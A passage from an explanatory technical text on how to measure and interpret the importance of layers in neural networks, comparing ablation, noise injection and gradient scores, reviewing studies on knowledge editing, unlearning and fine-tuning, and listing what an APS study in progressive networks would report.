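In transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, the early layers were the most necessary and the late layers changed most. In the four Mamba models, the rankings of layers by necessity and by change agreed modestly. The correlation between the two rankings was close to zero in the two largest transformers and in Falcon-Mamba, so a large model may not show either pattern.

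The first layer accounted for 62% of the transformers' total necessity on average, but leaving it out only weakened the mean correlation for models up to 14 billion parameters from −0.39 to −0.35. The correlation also kept the same sign in all 13 models that Abbes and colleagues retrained by fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA. The results were less reassuring when they restricted both scores to one part of each layer. For the attention parts, the correlation was −0.58 in Llama-3.1-8B but only −0.07 in Qwen3-8B. For the fully connected parts, it was −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B and +0.15 in Qwen3-8B. Some of the disagreement in Qwen3-8B may therefore come from comparing different parts of a layer.

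#### Where gradient scores fall

In the transformers, layers with large gradients tended to be necessary but not plastic. The size of the gradient with respect to a layer's weights had a mean correlation of +0.47 with necessity and −0.66 with plasticity. Training can move a weight with a large gradient only a short way, because the distance also depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weight moves. If the loss is a quadratic bowl, the distance to the bottom is the gradient divided by the curvature. A weight with a gradient of 4 and a curvature of 8 moves by 0.5, while one with a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 0.5 moves by 2.

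These correlations are for weight gradients, so they don't show how AFS would rank the same layers. They are still a reason not to use a gradient score to predict which layers fine-tuning will change.

#### Where to train

A large update doesn't show that a layer is a good one to train, either. Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned only the most plastic layers of six transformers, then only the least plastic ones, on ten tasks. Training the most plastic layers gave the better score on only 23% of tasks for the Llama models and 29% for the Qwen models, although the average differences in score were small.

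Training the most plastic layers on two tasks in a row also caused more forgetting than training the least plastic layers. In transformers, perplexity on the first task rose 3.2-fold after training on the second, compared with 2.3-fold for the least plastic layers. In Mamba-style models, the increases were 2.1-fold and 2.0-fold, respectively.

### What takes the missing part's place

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the removed part, so ablation isn't necessarily simpler than adding noise. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, tested the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and found very large differences between them. The main test replaced a layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights, rather than removing the layer. A second test, on 13 of the layers, added Gaussian noise with a standard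 deviation half that of the weights. The table shows the change in perplexity for some of the layers, which Wietrzykowski numbers from 0 to 29.

| Layer | Neighbours' average | Noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +63,419% | +19,030% |
| 10 | +9,871% | +160% |
| 24 | +115% | +19% |
| 14 | +5% | −14% |
| 17 | −0.6% | −18% |
| 0 | 0% (listed) | +71% |
| 29 | 0% (listed) | +5,604% |

Both tests rank layer 11 first, but they disagree widely about layers 10 and 29. Averaging the neighbours' weights shows whether they can replace the layer. If they can't, the averaged layer may produce harmful output, which does more damage than no output.

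Wietrzykowski calls layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers" because the model did better with noise in them. Replacing layer 17 also did no harm. But the test text was only ten sentences, so a gain of 0.6% could easily be chance, and even the larger gains might not hold for other text. Repeating the tests with more text and several draws of noise would show whether the gains are real.

Layers 0 and 29 probably have scores of zero only because each has a single neighbour, so the averaging formula doesn't apply to them. Noise in layer 29 raised perplexity from 22.6 to 1,289. Wietrzykowski nevertheless labels both layers redundant, which makes a later experiment hard to interpret. In that experiment, multiplying the weights of nine redundant layers by 0.7 raised perplexity to 928, and setting them to zero raised it to 15.5 million. This could mean that the layers back each other up. But exactly nine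 layers in the full table are labelled redundant, including layers 0 and 29, so those two may have caused most of the increase.

Anyone reading a published ranking can also check what replaced each part, how much data the test used, whether the method works for the first and last layers, and whether a second method gives a similar order.

### Training a network without the part

A trained network may depend on a part only because the part was there during training. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch without the feed-forward network in some layers. A feed-forward network is the fully connected part of a transformer layer. They kept the attention parts and enlarged the remaining feed-forward networks so that the total number of parameters stayed the same.

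The models had 12, 24 or 40 layers. Between 10% and 90% of the layers kept their feed-forward networks, in one block at the start, middle or end. Keeping them in only 10–30% of the layers usually hurt performance, with perplexity on Wikipedia text up to 19% worse than in a standard model. The best arrangement kept them in the middle 70% of layers and consistently beat the standard design. In a 40-layer model, that leaves six layers at each end without a feed-forward network.

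Early layers were the most necessary in the transformers that Abbes and colleagues tested, yet Ikeda and colleagues' models did better without the feed-forward parts of their early layers. These results are compatible because ablation removes a part that the network has learned to use, while a network trained without that part can learn to do its work elsewhere. The comparison isn't exact. Abbes and colleagues bypassed whole layers, whereas Ikeda and colleagues kept the attention parts and made other layers larger. The experiment by Ikeda and colleagues therefore shows where feed-forward capacity is best placed, not the effect of reducing it.

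### Does locating a part show where to edit?

Researchers often look for where a model stores a fact so that they can change the fact there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a standard way of locating facts doesn't help in choosing where to change them.

They located 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, using causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that Zhang and Nanda also tested. They then used ROME, an editing method that alters one weight matrix, to make the model give a false answer, such as saying that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They tried this at nine layers for each fact.

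The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the method's usual target, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there (correlation −0.13).

The 94.7% exaggerates the contrast. The average success of the edits was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance must have come from failures there, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

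In their interpretation, tracing shows where information passes through the network, while editing depends on where a change can best alter the output. An edit to one layer may override information in other layers.

#### Successful edits elsewhere

If an edit can work in many places, its success is weak evidence that the researcher has found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with a model of 1,024 attention heads. They chose the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while editing 16 random heads often did nothing. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as an edit that could change every head. They then tried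 editing single heads, and five of the 24 they picked at random worked just as well.

#### Parts that move during training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found another problem with using the location of important weights to guide fine-tuning. They trained only the 800 weight matrices that mattered most for a task. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random matrices. Which matrices mattered most changed during training, especially in the attention parts, so the original selection went out of date. Selecting the matrices that mattered most after unrestricted fine-tuning gave much better results.

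The layers that store facts moved less. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to forget facts about biology, it scored 0.736 for forgetting with the located matrices and 0.716 with random ones, a small advantage for a method that takes much more work.

The frozen source columns of a progressive network can't change in this way, but the final column can change how it uses them. An APS score therefore describes only the version of the network tested.

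#### When the location is known

Location may still matter. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models so that invented personal details, such as e-mail addresses, could alter only certain weights. They therefore knew where the details were stored when they tested methods for making a model forget them. They scored how well each method's changes picked out these weights, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best existing method scored 0.515.

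A simple method that was given the right weights scored 0.915, as expected. More usefully, it unlearned the e-mail addresses well, kept most of the model's other abilities, and leaked the fewest addresses when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover them by further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well. Ordinary training may also spread a fact over far more weights than this artificial procedure did.

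Knowing the correct place to edit can therefore help, but current methods often fail to find it. Nobody seems to have tested whether APS predicts where to edit a network. Even if column 1 has a share of 0.94 in some layer, it might be easier to alter how the network plays by changing column 2.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

**Pruning.** The experimenter should test a pruning plan by removing the parts and measuring the loss in performance. The whole set must be removed together, since parts that are harmless to remove singly can compensate for each other's absence. If the plan includes further training after pruning, the test should include it too.

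Gradients can provide a shortlist of layers with little compute. Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, added up the size of each layer's gradients throughout training. The totals had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the damage from bypassing each layer in a 16-layer transformer, and 0.83 in an image classifier. Removing the layers with the smallest totals generally preserved perplexity better than standard pruning rules. But gradient size didn't cause the differences in importance. Forcing all layers to have equally large gradients during training made the late layers less important, not more.

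**Numerical precision.** Noise is the natural choice for deciding how coarsely a network can store its activations. Here the experimenter needs the undivided critical precision and a much smaller drop than 50%. Suppose the score falls by 5% when the noise variance is 0.01 times the activations' variance. Rounding to steps of size $d$ produces errors with a variance of about $d^2/12$, so the largest acceptable step is

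$$d = \sqrt{12 \times 0.01} \approx 0.35$$

standard deviations. If the activations span eight standard deviations, they need about 23 levels, which fit into 5 bits (32 levels). This is only a starting point, because rounding errors aren't random in the way that Gaussian noise is, and rounding every layer at once does more damage than rounding one. The final test is to round the whole network and measure its score.

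APS is the best measure for studying transfer because it was designed to compare old features with new ones. It shows what the trained network depends on, but not what helped it learn. To find out what helped, the experimenter should train the final column again without the lateral connections from one layer and compare the learning curves. The comparison should also include a random source column as a control, as in the experiments by Rusu and colleagues.

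**Explaining a mechanism.** Adding noise can suggest which parts of the network to examine, but it can't show what a signal represents. A better test is to copy one layer's activations from one screen to another that differs only in the ball's height. If the layer carries the ball's height, the paddle should move as if the ball were where it was in the first screen. The experimenter should repeat the test at randomly chosen sites, trying equally hard to make it work there, for the reason Wang and Veitch found.

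### What to report in an APS study

A reader needs the following details to judge an APS result or repeat it:

1. **Networks and games.** Give the architecture, the order in which the columns learned their games, and the number of networks trained from different random starts.
2. **Noise.** State where it enters, how often the random numbers change, which screens supplied the activation variances, and whether negative values after a ReLU were set back to zero.
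3. **Target score.** Give the clean score, the floor and the exact threshold, and confirm that every column in a layer had the same one.
4. **Curves.** Show the scores at each noise level, the number of games and the fitting method.
5. **Critical precisions.** Publish these next to the shares, with an interval for each. If noise never reached the threshold, give the upper limit on the precision instead of a zero.
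6. **Other thresholds.** Report the shares for drops of 25% and 75% as well as 50%.
7. **Removal.** Give the score after removing each column's layer separately and after removing them together.
8. **Gradient scores.** If the study uses AFS, print the formula and say whether it adds up the Fisher values before or after dividing.

### Three claims to test against an APS table

In the first convolutional layer of the earlier worked example, column 1, which had learned the old game, had a share of 0.94, and column 2 had 0.06. Suppose researchers with these results make three claims about this layer.

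*"The network's play is more sensitive to noise in the old features than in the new ones."* This claim is **supported** as long as the interval around 0.94 stays above 0.50, because the test measured this sensitivity and the two columns are in the same layer.

The claim *"We can delete column 2's first layer, because its share is only 0.06"* is **not supported**. The share shows that this layer tolerates much more noise than column 1's first layer. The network might still need a constant output from it, or use it as a backup. Testing the claim requires deleting the layer and replaying the game.

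The claim *"The network learned the new game faster because it reused the old first-layer features"* is **not supported**. The table describes the network after training and doesn't measure how fast it learned. Reusing the old features could even have slowed it down. Supporting the claim would require training networks with and without those lateral connections and showing that the ones with them learned faster.
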